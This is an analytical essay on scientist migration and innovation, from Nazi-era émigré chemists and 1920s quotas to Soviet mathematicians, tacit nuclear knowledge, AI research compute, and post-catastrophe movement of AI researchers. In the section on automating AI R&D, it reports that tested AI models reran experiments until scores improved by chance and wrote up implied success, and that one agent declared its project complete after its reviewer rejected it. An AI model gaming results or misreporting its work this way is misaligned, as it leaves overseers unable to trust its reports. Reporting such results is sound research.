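*German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) studies chemistry because patents record chemists' inventions unusually well. It lists 535 chemists who taught at German and Austrian universities. The Nazis dismissed 93 of them, and 26 of those later worked in the United States.

The researchers treated the US Patent Office's classes of inventions as fields. The émigrés held patents in 60 fields. The comparison group was another 106 fields in which other German chemists held American patents but the émigrés did not. The researchers counted only patents by American inventors and excluded the émigrés' own.

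American inventors received an average of 149 patents a year in each émigré field before 1933 and 287 afterwards, a rise of 138. In the comparison fields the average rose by only about 30, from 218 to 249. The gap between the two rises, 108 patents a year, is an initial difference-in-differences estimate of the émigrés' effect. Adjusting for the age of each field, foreign patenting and agreements between companies to pool patents reduced the estimate to 75 a year, or 31% of the average in the comparison fields.

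The émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to grow anyway. The researchers therefore predicted which fields the émigrés would work in from the fields in which dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, since nobody chose a speciality in the 1920s with exile in mind. This raised the estimate to 71%. The researchers suggest that the simpler comparison was too low because antisemitism kept émigrés out of some of the most promising work. For example, the chemical company Du Pont reportedly rejected the eminent biochemist Carl Neuberg for looking too Jewish. But the second estimate is much less precise, with a margin of error from about 23% to 118%, so the two figures may not really differ.

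The increase in patenting came from newcomers, not from inventors already active before 1933, who may have patented slightly less because of the émigrés. Each émigré field attracted about 58 more new inventors a year than the comparison would predict, and three quarters of them had never patented in any of the 166 fields. Some had worked with the émigrés directly. The 47 people who shared a patent with an émigré had eight patents between them before 1933 and 568 afterwards, mostly in émigré fields.

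An extra 75 patents a year in each of 60 fields adds up to about 4,500 a year, with each patent counted once for every field it belongs to. That is a lot to attribute to 26 professors, only 13 of whom had American patents. At least 34 younger German chemists also moved to the United States and patented mostly in the same fields, so the estimate probably reflects a wider migration. It may also include some growth that would have happened without the émigrés. The gap between the fields was largest in the 1950s and early 1960s. When the researchers allowed for each field's earlier trend, many of the yearly estimates became too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

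### The quotas of the 1920s

American immigration law is the reverse case. The 1924 quota act limited arrivals from each European country to 2% of the number of people born there who were living in the United States in 1890, before most Eastern and Southern Europeans had come. Italian immigration fell by more than 90%, while immigration from Britain and Ireland fell by 19%.

The law exempted professors and students, but many still stayed away. Moser, Parsa and San (2025), in *Immigration and Innovation*, estimate that by 1956 the United States was missing 1,164 scientists born in Eastern and Southern Europe, more than half of whom would have come as students. The estimate assumes that, without the quotas, arrivals from these regions would have kept pace with arrivals from Northern and Western Europe. Among established scientists from the affected countries who had already come, 95% stayed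 for life, so the quotas did not drive them out.

The researchers used the wording of millions of publications to sort the physical sciences into 646 fields, and identified 332 in which scientists working in Eastern and Southern Europe had been active before the quotas. After 1924, patenting by American scientists grew much more slowly in those fields than in the others, and they produced about 30% fewer patents there than if the growth had been the same. The shortfall was 51% in fields where Eastern and Southern Europeans had outnumbered Americans and 22% where they had been a minority.

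Canada had no such quotas, and Canadian scientists' patenting did not fall in the same fields. This is some evidence that the affected fields were not running out of discoveries. However, the data include only about 2,600 scientists in Canada, compared with nearly 80,000 in the United States, so a moderate decline in Canada would have been hard to detect.

The missing immigrants' own inventions account for only about 6% of the lost patents. Nearly all the rest would have come from American-born scientists. Fewer of them worked in the affected fields, and those who did patented less. Moser, Parsa and San attribute this partly to lost collaboration and give the example of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, whom the United States kept out from 1954 to 1963. The American share of his new co-authors fell from 60% before 1954 to 24% during those years.

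The full size of this indirect effect is hard to believe. The study counts 21,674 missing patents and 568 missing physical scientists, or about 38 patents per scientist, who would have personally filed only two or three of them. The quotas also kept out far more labourers than scientists, which may have reduced invention too. Davison, Doran and Yoon (2025) found that patenting fell by 11% among inventors who were more exposed to the loss of immigrants, and by 15% in the more exposed counties. Companies that depended on large factories had the biggest declines, which suggests that a shortage of workers made some inventions less worthwhile. Moser, Parsa and San compared fields, which removes only the part of the labour shortage's effect that was the same in every field.

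### Soviet mathematicians in American departments

Borjas and Doran, whose NBER study counted the mathematicians who left the former Soviet Union, also measured the effect on American mathematicians. Only 336 of the émigrés settled in the United States, which had about 29,000 active mathematicians, but they published an average of 27 papers each from 1992 to 2008, compared with seven for the Americans.

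Soviet and American mathematics had developed separately for decades and had different strengths. In the late 1980s Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American paper, but only 0.06 on statistics. American specialists in integral equations therefore faced many new competitors after 1992, while American statisticians faced few.

The researchers measured how closely each American's earlier work matched Soviet mathematics. One of their measures, the index of similarity, is

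D = 1 − ½ Σ |a − s|

where a is the share of the American's papers in a given field, s is the share of Soviet papers in that field, and the sum runs over all 63 fields. Suppose an American wrote 60% of their papers on differential equations and 40% on statistics, while Soviet papers were half on differential equations and half on probability. The differences are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, which add up to 1, so the index is 0.5. Identical patterns would give 1, and patterns with no field in common would give 0.

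Borjas and Doran then used each American's age and publication record up to 1991 to predict how much that person would publish afterward. The table gives the number of papers per year from 1992 to 1999.

| Group | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter of Americans with the most Soviet-like work | 5,062 | 4,015 |
| Middle half | 3,519 | 3,607 |
| Quarter with the least Soviet-like work | 901 | 1,253 |
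| Soviet émigrés | none | 371 |
| Total | 9,482 | 9,245 |

The Americans most like the Soviets published 21% less than expected from their records. The émigrés' papers made up for much of the loss, and the remaining gap in the total is small enough to be due to chance. A longer comparison, up to 2008, found a total slightly higher than expected, but its margin of error rules out a gain of more than about 8%.

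According to a separate calculation, the arrival of the Soviets reduced output by about a third for an American whose papers matched the Soviet pattern perfectly, but hardly anyone's did. Measured by correlation, the average doctoral adviser's match was 0.09 out of a possible 1, which implies a loss of about 3%.

Many of the losses came from competition for jobs. The number of full-time mathematicians in American departments that grant doctorates rose only from 6,008 in 1990–91 to 6,147 four years later, and it fell at the leading departments. Unemployment among new American mathematics PhDs reached 12% in 1991. Americans whose specialities were similar to those of Soviet mathematicians became more likely to move, often to less productive institutions, or to stop publishing. The effect was strongest among people without secure posts.

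Counting papers may understate what the Soviets contributed. If journals print a roughly fixed number of pages, better mathematics can replace worse without increasing the number of papers. In 1990 the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis told The New York Times that he had asked a Soviet colleague, Nicolai Reshetikhin, about a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. He said nobody in America had been able to help, but Soviet mathematicians had worked on many such problems.

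### Why chemistry gained and mathematics did not

Established researchers did not become more productive in either study. In chemistry the gain came from newcomers. The totals for mathematics leave out Americans who entered the field after 1989, but these newcomers do not seem to have made up the difference. Doctoral students of Soviet advisers published about 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than other students, but only 3% of students had such an adviser. Students of Americans with Soviet-like specialities did worse, and by the researchers' rough calculation their losses outweighed the gains of students with Soviet advisers.

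A more important difference is that chemistry could expand. Chemical companies could hire more people to work in a profitable new field, and the patent office did not limit the number of inventions it accepted. But a mathematics department that hired a Soviet professor usually had one fewer post for an American.

Borjas and Doran's *Which Peers Matter?* models how an influx of researchers affects productivity. If the number of researchers and the stock of ideas both grow by m per cent while posts, journals and computers stay fixed, the productivity of an additional researcher changes by roughly (φ − k) × m per cent. Here φ is the percentage by which everyone's output rises when the stock of ideas grows by 1%, and k is the share of output that depends on the fixed resources. Once those resources have also grown by m per cent, the change is φ × m per cent.

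If φ is 0.2 and k is 0.3, for example, a 10% influx lowers productivity by 1% at first and raises it by 2% later. The same newcomers can therefore seem to harm or help productivity, depending on whether anyone funds more posts. The chemistry study covered nearly 40 years after the émigrés arrived and the mathematics study covered 16, so resources also had longer to adjust in chemistry.

What the newcomers knew also mattered. The émigré chemists brought knowledge that was scarce in the United States. Before 1933, American inventors had about a third fewer patents per field in the chemists' fields than in the comparison group. Soviet mathematicians brought new methods too, but in their strongest fields they competed with Americans who had already built careers there.

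### How far ideas travelled with the people

A country does not always need to recruit a scientist to learn from their published work. American organisations had been translating Soviet journals since 1949, but many Americans did not read the translations. In January 1962 NASA announced that a satellite had discovered a radiation belt around the Earth. Soviet rockets had found the belt in 1959, and the result had already appeared in English.

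Borjas and Doran found that the share of American mathematicians' citations going to Soviet papers roughly tripled after 1990. Even papers already in print before the collapse gained citations.

Some of this was due to visits, conferences and email. Ganguli (2015), in *Immigration and Ideas*, tried to isolate the part due to migration and found that citations to Soviet-era work rose in the American cities and scientific fields where Russian scientists arrived. Ganguli also paired 1980s papers by scientists who later moved to the United States with similar papers by scientists who stayed in Russia. Americans cited the two sets at similar rates before the move, but afterwards they cited the migrants' papers more. The count excluded citations by the migrants themselves and by anyone writing with a Russian co-author.

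The gain was small and lasted only a few years. It was larger in chemistry and the life sciences than in physics and mathematics, possibly because an experimental method is harder to learn from a paper than a proof is, but the data are not enough to test this explanation. They also don't show whether Americans learned things that mattered, since researchers cite some papers because they depend on the results and mention others only in passing. A migrant's newer work and unpublished know-how may be the most useful things they bring, but these would not appear in citations to papers from the 1980s.

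### Losing scientists compared with losing buildings

*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares two losses at German and Austrian universities, the scientists the Nazis dismissed in the 1930s and the buildings Allied bombing destroyed in the 1940s. Both hit some science departments much harder than others, for reasons that had little to do with how productive those departments would otherwise have become.

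A department that lost 10% of its scientists produced 0.2 standard deviations less research, and the decline persisted. Output fell by 0.05 standard deviations in departments that lost 10% of their facilities, but later recovered.

A standard deviation measures how widely departments differ in output. If their outputs followed a bell curve, about two thirds of departments would be within one standard deviation of the average. A fall of 0.2 standard deviations would then move a department from the middle of the ranking to above only 42% of the others. A fall of 0.05 would leave it above 48%. Research output is usually more lopsided than a bell curve, so these positions are approximate.

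The loss lasted because departments hired weaker replacements. Dismissing star scientists caused much larger declines, since they attract other good scientists. The professors who stayed published about as much as before, according to Waldinger's earlier work, but doctoral students whose eminent supervisors had left did worse.

Borjas and Doran found a similar effect among the mathematicians who stayed in the former Soviet Union. When an extra 10% of the people working on the same topics emigrated, those who remained published about 7% more papers, presumably because they had fewer rivals. Losing collaborators had no clear effect on the average mathematician, but for the 5% with the best collaborators, output fell by 8% for every 10% of those collaborators who left. This may help explain why Americans published less after the quotas even though they too had fewer rivals, since some had also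 lost people they would have worked with.

Losing a tenth of the staff differs from losing a tenth of the buildings because scientists can share the remaining rooms but cannot easily do an absent colleague's research. Research in the 1940s also relied less on expensive equipment than much of it does now. The universities recovered from the bombing in countries that eventually had the money to rebuild them, so the study cannot show how long recovery would have taken in a country that stayed poor.

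### Equipment that scientists made themselves

In January 2002 a fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz destroyed two laboratories that did cancer-related research. The university estimated the damage at $4 million, but one of the scientists was more concerned about genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop and might take as long to replace.

*The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production* (Baruffaldi and Gaessler, 2026) studies about a hundred such accidents, crimes and natural disasters in Europe and North America, excluding any with casualties. It compares each of the 244 affected laboratory heads with a similar scientist elsewhere. Afterwards, the affected scientists published 16% fewer papers on average, and their output had not recovered 20 years later. The decline was about twice as large for their most important papers as for those in the bottom half by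 importance.

The lasting decline was among scientists who had lost specialised capital, meaning equipment, material or data that they had made for their own work and could not buy again, such as the strains at Santa Cruz. Those who lost only generic capital, such as benches and microscopes that suppliers sell, had at most a temporary decline, lasting about two years. This difference explains the apparent conflict with the finding that bombed departments recovered.

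Specialised capital takes so long to replace because it is partly made of time. In Baruffaldi and Gaessler's model, the stock of it grows each year by

i × G

where i is the share of working time that a scientist spends building it and G is the amount of generic capital available. If G stays at 1, a scientist who spends a third of each year on the task needs three years to build one unit. Insurance can restore G within months but cannot return the three years, and every year spent rebuilding leaves less time for new research.

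Old equipment can also hold a scientist back. Scientists in older laboratories were more likely to change topic after losing specialised capital, and their output recovered. Some scientists in very old laboratories who lost only standard equipment became more productive because they got modern replacements. But heads of older laboratories may also have had more money and collaborators, so the age of the equipment may not fully explain these results.

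Other evidence supports the view that the loss of equipment caused the decline. Scientists who lost less than $100,000 were barely affected, as were colleagues in the same department whose laboratories escaped damage. The study's main weakness is that each laboratory's losses had to be estimated from news reports and a survey.

The two sets of results are compatible because the study followed individuals and Waldinger followed departments. A department can recover by hiring someone whose work does not depend on the lost material, even if the scientist who lost it never recovers. Together, though, the results show that "brains matter more than buildings" is too simple. A scientist who emigrates without a collection of specimens or a purpose-built instrument may have much less to offer than their past publications suggest.

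### What follows for recruitment, and for secret work

A country is likely to gain most from foreign experts if they know things its own people do not and it can pay for more posts and equipment as they arrive. Much of the gain will come years later, from people the newcomers train or attract. A country that loses its leading scientists can expect lasting damage because it will have trouble attracting good replacements. It can replace ordinary buildings and equipment if it still has money and suppliers, but it cannot quickly replace specialised ones.

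This rule comes from open research, and it may not hold for weapons. Moser, Voena and Waldinger could not apply their method to the émigré physicists, including those on the Manhattan Project, because the physicists' work was often secret and rarely patented. Averages over thousands of patents are also a poor guide to a programme in which a single calculation or a few months' delay could matter more than everything else its staff produce.

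Some of the causes would also work differently in a weapons programme. A government in a hurry can create as many posts as it needs, so newcomers need not displace anyone. But secrecy limits how far their knowledge spreads. The émigré chemists had their effect by attracting American inventors to their fields, while the German rocket engineers on Gorodomlya could hardly attract Soviet engineers when officials kept them away from new projects. Physical capital probably matters more too. A bombed university could buy new microscopes, but a state that loses a uranium enrichment plant may find nobody willing to sell it another.

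## Whether AI researchers still carry scarce knowledge

The émigré chemists of the 1930s knew things that few Americans did. AI researchers might not bring a new country such scarce knowledge, because anyone can download a strong AI model and AI systems now do part of the research. A researcher's value also depends on compute, since nobody can test many ideas without it.

### Knowledge in papers, files and heads

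Much of what an AI lab needs to know is public. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and datasets of different years from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they cut it by a factor of about 44. The exact figures may not hold for frontier models, because these models used at most a ten-millionth of the compute in a training run of 10^26 operations, roughly the scale of a recent frontier model. But any country with good engineers can use the public methods and datasets without recruiting anyone.

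A lab's weights and code are usually secret, but a departing employee or a thief could copy the files. Some developers also publish their weights. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open-weight model of October 2026 scored about as well on cybersecurity tests as the top closed models of six or seven months earlier. Someone who smuggled out a frontier model's weights would therefore put the new country about half a year ahead of what it could download, at least in that field.

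The rest is in people's heads, and it includes secrets as well as skills. Some secrets are short enough for a researcher to pass on in an afternoon, such as the fact that an expensive approach failed. Tacit knowledge takes longer to teach, but it also stays useful for longer, because a rival who discovers a secret independently no longer needs the person who knew it.

Outsiders rarely get to see how valuable AI companies' secrets are. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had staff inside Anthropic from August to October 2026 to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. Anthropic said the aim was to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".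 The redactions suggest that Anthropic's staff know things that would help a competitor, although companies often redact more than they need to.

Some of this knowledge probably concerns reinforcement learning, the stage after pre-training in which a model learns by trial and error to solve problems. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude models were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of overall ability. The gain in scores must have come mostly from later training, which the leading American labs say little about.

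### Why copying the atomic bomb was hard

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made the classic argument that tacit knowledge matters in a 1995 article, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). They argued that the world could "uninvent" nuclear weapons. If nobody designed or tested one for about two generations, the skills would die with the people who had them. Textbooks and drawings would survive, but later designers would have to reinvent much of the bomb.

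Their first evidence was the growth of Los Alamos. Most of the physics was ready by April 1943, when Robert Serber explained it to the first recruits in five lectures. Some physicists thought the rest would be easy once they had enough uranium or plutonium. The first plans, drawn up in 1942, called for 38 scientists and assistants. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. One reason was a decision to purify plutonium there, but the physicists had also badly underestimated the engineering.

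MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. By then American designers could simulate an explosion with computer programs of up to a million lines. MacKenzie and Spinardi's newspaper article based on the research, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, reports that the designers insisted they still needed judgement to use these programs, and that the United States had only a few dozen fully experienced designers.

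The third kind of evidence was other countries' attempts to copy the bomb. Soviet physicists were excellent, had Klaus Fuchs's sketch of the plutonium bomb, and were given top priority by Stalin. They still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. The delay was not all due to missing skills, since the Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium while recovering from the war.

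Britain's case is stronger evidence against the idea that a few experts can carry a technology home. Several British scientists had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, yet Britain also took longer than the Manhattan Project and produced a different design. Having less money may explain some of the delay, but much of the skill also belonged to engineers and technicians who had stayed in America.

An American experiment in the 1960s came out differently. According to Nautilus, the Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons design to design a bomb from unclassified sources. They produced a credible design in about three years. They did not have to build it, though, so they avoided the practical problems that had taken so much effort at Los Alamos.

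MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted that tacit knowledge was only a partial barrier to building nuclear weapons. People in later programmes knew that a bomb was possible and roughly how hard it was to make. They could get some of the skills from civilian nuclear power or conventional weapons, and might settle for a cruder design.

### How AI differs from the bomb

Like Los Alamos, a frontier AI lab has practical knowledge that is scarce elsewhere. Published papers leave out many practical details, and a training run on tens of thousands of chips can fail in ways that a small experiment never would. But a state that obtained a model's weights would have the finished product, whereas a state with a bomb blueprint would still have to build the bomb. To use the weights, it would need people who can run large computer systems, and far more countries have those than have people who can train a frontier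 model.

AI skills are probably also easier to rebuild than skills in nuclear weapons design. Full nuclear tests were expensive and rare, so designers had few chances to check their judgement. AI researchers can run thousands of small experiments if they have enough chips. DeepSeek built up much of the necessary skill with staff who were mostly trained in China, though they had American papers to learn from and some colleagues with experience abroad.

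The largest difference between a bomb and an AI model is that the model can help design its successor. It can write code, run experiments and explain published methods to someone who has never used them. If it does this well enough, a country with the weights and chips might need few or no foreign researchers.

### Can AI do the research itself?

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on December 4, 2026, that algorithmic progress, which means getting more ability from the same compute, had dominated recent gains in what AI models can do. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) adds that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. This progress makes researchers valuable only if people are still needed to find better methods.

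*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent something comparable to Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent training method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen SDPO, and each was given 3,000 hours of chip time.

Neither model came close to matching SDPO's gain. Sol's method achieved 35% of it on a generous reading, but only 15% once Epoch allowed for the method's slower training. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until they got a better score by chance, and their write-ups implied success, so a person would have had to check everything.

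Newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper did better but still fell short of the original result. So did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the paper. Like the Soviet physicists with Fuchs's sketch, the models had a description of something that worked but could not easily reproduce it. This is some evidence that AI research still requires skills that a paper does not convey and that the models of mid-2026 did not fully have.

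However, the test covered only one method, which had worked well enough to publish. Epoch did not give the same task to human researchers who had never heard of SDPO, and most of them might have failed too. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released stronger models since.

Kirgis and colleagues found similar weaknesses in July 2026 when they gave AI agents two research questions whose answers people had found but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. R&D World reports that one agent declared its project complete seven hours early, just after its own automated reviewer had rejected it again. Another spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days, leaving about 100 hours it could not use.

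Most of the evidence that AI can replace researchers comes from inside the labs, where AI now writes most of the code. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June 2026 that people were making less than 10% of the decisions about the direction of its research. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later training of a smaller model on its own after a fairly vague instruction.

METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. It was also confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Other analyses of the data gave estimates from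 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.

AI has also solved famous problems in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Around 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. In November mathematicians using AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers open since 1859. These results make it hard to argue that AI cannot have important new ideas. But a computer can check a proof with certainty and little computation, while testing an idea in AI research uses scarce chips and often gives an ambiguous answer.

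The failures and the acceleration are compatible, because Epoch's models worked alone and Anthropic's worked with experienced researchers who could reject bad ideas. As long as people have to do some of the work, their part limits the overall speed. If they must do 5% of it, for example, research can go at most 20 times faster than without AI, however quickly AI does the rest. The few people who can do that 5% would become worth more to a lab, while many others would become worth less. If AI learned to do the last 5% too, even the best researchers could very quickly lose most of what makes them worth recruiting.

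### How far labour can replace compute

A country that gains researchers, human or AI, does not necessarily gain chips. Economists often describe a case like this with the formula

Y = (aC^r + (1 − a)L^r)^(1/r)

where Y is research output, C is the compute available for experiments and L is research labour. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labour. The number r is at most 1 and measures how easily one can replace the other. When r is high, a lab short of chips can make up for it by thinking harder about which experiments to run. When r is well below zero, extra people mostly wait for chips.

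Suppose a is 0.5 and compute, labour and output all start at 1. The table shows what happens when either compute or labour changes while the other stays fixed. It includes the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − r), because most published estimates use it. Compute and labour are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

| r | σ | Output with ten times the labour | Output with unlimited labour | Output with a tenth of the compute |
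|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 0.18 |
| Close to 0 | 1 | 3.2 | No limit | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.3 | No limit | 0.43 |

If r is −1, even an unlimited number of researchers could only double output. If r is 0.5, ten times as many researchers would more than quadruple it. Whether recruiting researchers is worthwhile for a country with few chips therefore depends heavily on r.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over those years. The labs used so much more of it per employee that staff made up a smaller share of their costs, as one would expect if compute can replace labour. Their estimate was 2.58. If a is 0.5, ten times the labour would then multiply output by about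 4.6.

But labs may need experiments nearly as large as their newest models, and these experiments became more expensive because models grew faster than chips got cheaper. Labs still spent a growing share of their money on them, which suggests that extra researchers could not replace the experiments. When Whitfill and Wu measured compute this way, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero, ten times the labour would add nothing.

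The data are too limited to show which version is right. There were only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the headcounts did not separate researchers from other staff. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for how labs divide their compute. It came from a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every lab and year. That assumption held the number of near-frontier experiments constant, which makes the second estimate especially doubtful. The first estimate depends on how compute prices are calculated. It fell to 0.89 when they used a different method, which would make compute and labour weak complements.

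Better data may come from the labs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how the company allocates its compute and how much of its research is done by AI.

METR's findings offer another way to estimate how far labour can replace compute. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasons that if Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast overall, its algorithms must be improving about two to three times as fast, since training compute contributes the rest. Cotra assumes that r is close to 0 and that compute and labour count equally, so output grows with the square root of labour. The labs would then have needed four to nine times as much labour for that speedup, and perhaps ten times by now because new ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own gain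 at about 12 times.

The match is less impressive than it looks, because Cotra chose the value of r and people are poor judges of their own productivity. Earlier in 2026, *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic had sped up by a factor of only about 1.6. METR's result still counts against very low values of r. If r were −1 and a were 0.5, no amount of AI labour could more than double the rate of algorithmic progress unless compute for experiments also grew faster. But such values would still be possible if the true acceleration was nearer 1.4 times.

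A single value of r also leaves out several possible shortages. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats human labour, compute for experiments, compute for running AI models and compute for training as separate possible bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI labour can replace human labour but leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training. Nobody can yet say with confidence whether ten times the labour would quadruple the output of a lab with fixed compute or barely change it.

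### What a researcher can do with fewer chips

The amount of compute in a country affects which knowledge is useful there, as well as how much research gets done. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) explains that many new methods help little in small training runs and a great deal in large ones. In one invented example, a method makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and 4 times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. A researcher who had perfected such a method in California would have little use for it in a country with only a few thousand chips. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection of training data matters most for small models, so someone skilled at that might be more useful in such a country.

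A training run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 29,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 100 days, with the chips running at 40% of their maximum speed. Many governments could in principle buy that many. backslashN (2026), writing on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform*, worried that Kaplan's figures meant dangerous models could be trained in data centres that nobody would monitor. A reply pointed out that Kaplan's statement covers most of Anthropic's 2026 models, and that the largest may have used more compute. The figure for a single run also excludes the experiments that come before it, and Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

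Chips are generic capital, so a country can replace them as long as someone will sell them. A country that loses its chips and cannot buy more also loses AI labour, because AI models need chips to run. Suppose a lab has 100 researchers and AI systems that do the work of another 900. If it loses nine tenths of its chips, its experiments shrink by 90% and its AI systems do the work of only 90 people. Its total labour falls from the equivalent of 1,000 researchers to 190.

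When a is 0.5, the lab's output falls to between 13% and 14% of its earlier level for all three values of r in the table. How easily labour can replace compute makes little difference here, because the lab has lost most of both. But its 100 human researchers, who did a tenth of the work before, now do more than half.

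## Where AI researchers would go after a nuclear war or severe pandemic

A lab that lost most of its chips in a catastrophe would rely more on its human researchers, so a government that still wanted advanced AI would have a reason to look for such researchers. Nobody appears to have studied where they would go.

The closest discussion of this question is a few paragraphs in a long forecast, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), which doesn't cover where evacuated researchers would go. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that AI experts cluster in the San Francisco Bay Area and London. They argue that losing thousands of these experts to death, the draft or evacuation could plausibly set the field back by years, and that survivors of a deliberate attack on researchers might not want to continue. They put the chance of a nuclear war between great powers by 2043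 at 10%, and the chance that a pandemic would delay advanced AI past that date also at 10%. Their overall estimate, a 0.4% chance of such AI by 2043, now looks too low.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise* (2013) argues that war makes governments spend heavily on new technology, take more risks to get it first and cooperate less. In *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) expects that most technology would survive a nuclear war, and that the surviving powers would be more fearful, hostile and inclined to rush to build AI. If they are right, demand for AI researchers would return once a state could feed its people and run a data centre.

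In an online discussion of the essay *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*, one commenter argued that a war between NATO and Russia could leave China to dominate advanced AI development. The essay's author replied that the United States might attack China too, to avoid losing its position, and that there had been little research on such questions. Neither discussed migration, so any forecast of it is an inference from history, peacetime data on researchers and the location of chips.

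### From survivors to arrivals

Suppose 1,000 AI researchers work in a country that suffers a nuclear attack. If 70% survive, half of the survivors can reach a working airport or border crossing, and the government lets 60% of those leave, 210 can go abroad. The percentages are invented, but they show why the appeal of Toronto or Singapore might matter to only a small part of the original group.

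Survival in a nuclear war would depend mostly on where people were at the time, and in a pandemic on the disease. Even if most people survived a pandemic, a small team could lose essential members. If a disease killed one person in ten at random, a group of 31, the number of DeepSeek's core authors, would have a 4% chance of losing nobody.

Survivors then have to travel. Ukraine closed its airspace to civilian flights on the first day of the 2022 invasion, so people left by road and rail. An engineer in Seattle could try to drive to Canada, but one in San Francisco would need far more fuel, and one in London would need a boat or the Channel Tunnel.

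Researchers may also need permission to leave. Leading AI staff in China already need approval for foreign trips, and American regulations let officials stop some foreigners from leaving. A war might lead governments to restrict departures further, as it did in Ukraine, or it might leave nobody to guard the border.

Countries usually admit their own citizens even when they exclude everyone else. About two thirds of the NeurIPS authors working in the United States took their first degree abroad, so many of them probably have the right to live in another country. Those who have become American citizens may have lost that right. China does not recognise dual nationality, so a Beijing-born researcher with an American passport counted as a foreigner when it closed its border in 2020. India does not allow dual citizenship either. It gives former citizens a status that lets them live and work there,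 but in March 2020 it suspended their visa-free entry.

A researcher who gets through all this would still need colleagues and compute. Almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share of AI compute at about 11%. That would leave roughly 15% for all other countries, though the two figures use different measures.

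That is enough for several countries to do serious work. The world has the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). One per cent of that is 171,000 chips, nearly six times as many as it would take to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 100 days. The chips would have to be in one place and have electricity. They would be hard to replace, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all leading AI chips.

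Even in peacetime, investors care more about how soon a data centre can get power than about the price of that power. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime. After a catastrophe, a country with a working grid and spare capacity would have power that data centres could not quickly buy elsewhere.

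### A simple model of the choice

Economists often describe how migrants choose between countries with a formula that also works for AI researchers who are free to go. The share who choose destination d is

exp(V_d) / Σ exp(V_k)

where the sum runs over every open destination k. V is a score for how attractive a place is:

V = ties + compute + pay + safety − cost of the move

The cost includes danger and visa trouble as well as money. The expression exp(V) is e, about 2.72, raised to the power V, so each extra point of V makes a place about 2.72 times as popular relative to the others. Some people choose a place with a lower score for private reasons, such as a sick parent or a spouse's job, which the model treats as random. *A practitioners' guide to gravity models of international migration* (Beine, Bertoli and Fernández-Huertas Moraga, 2014) gives the derivation.

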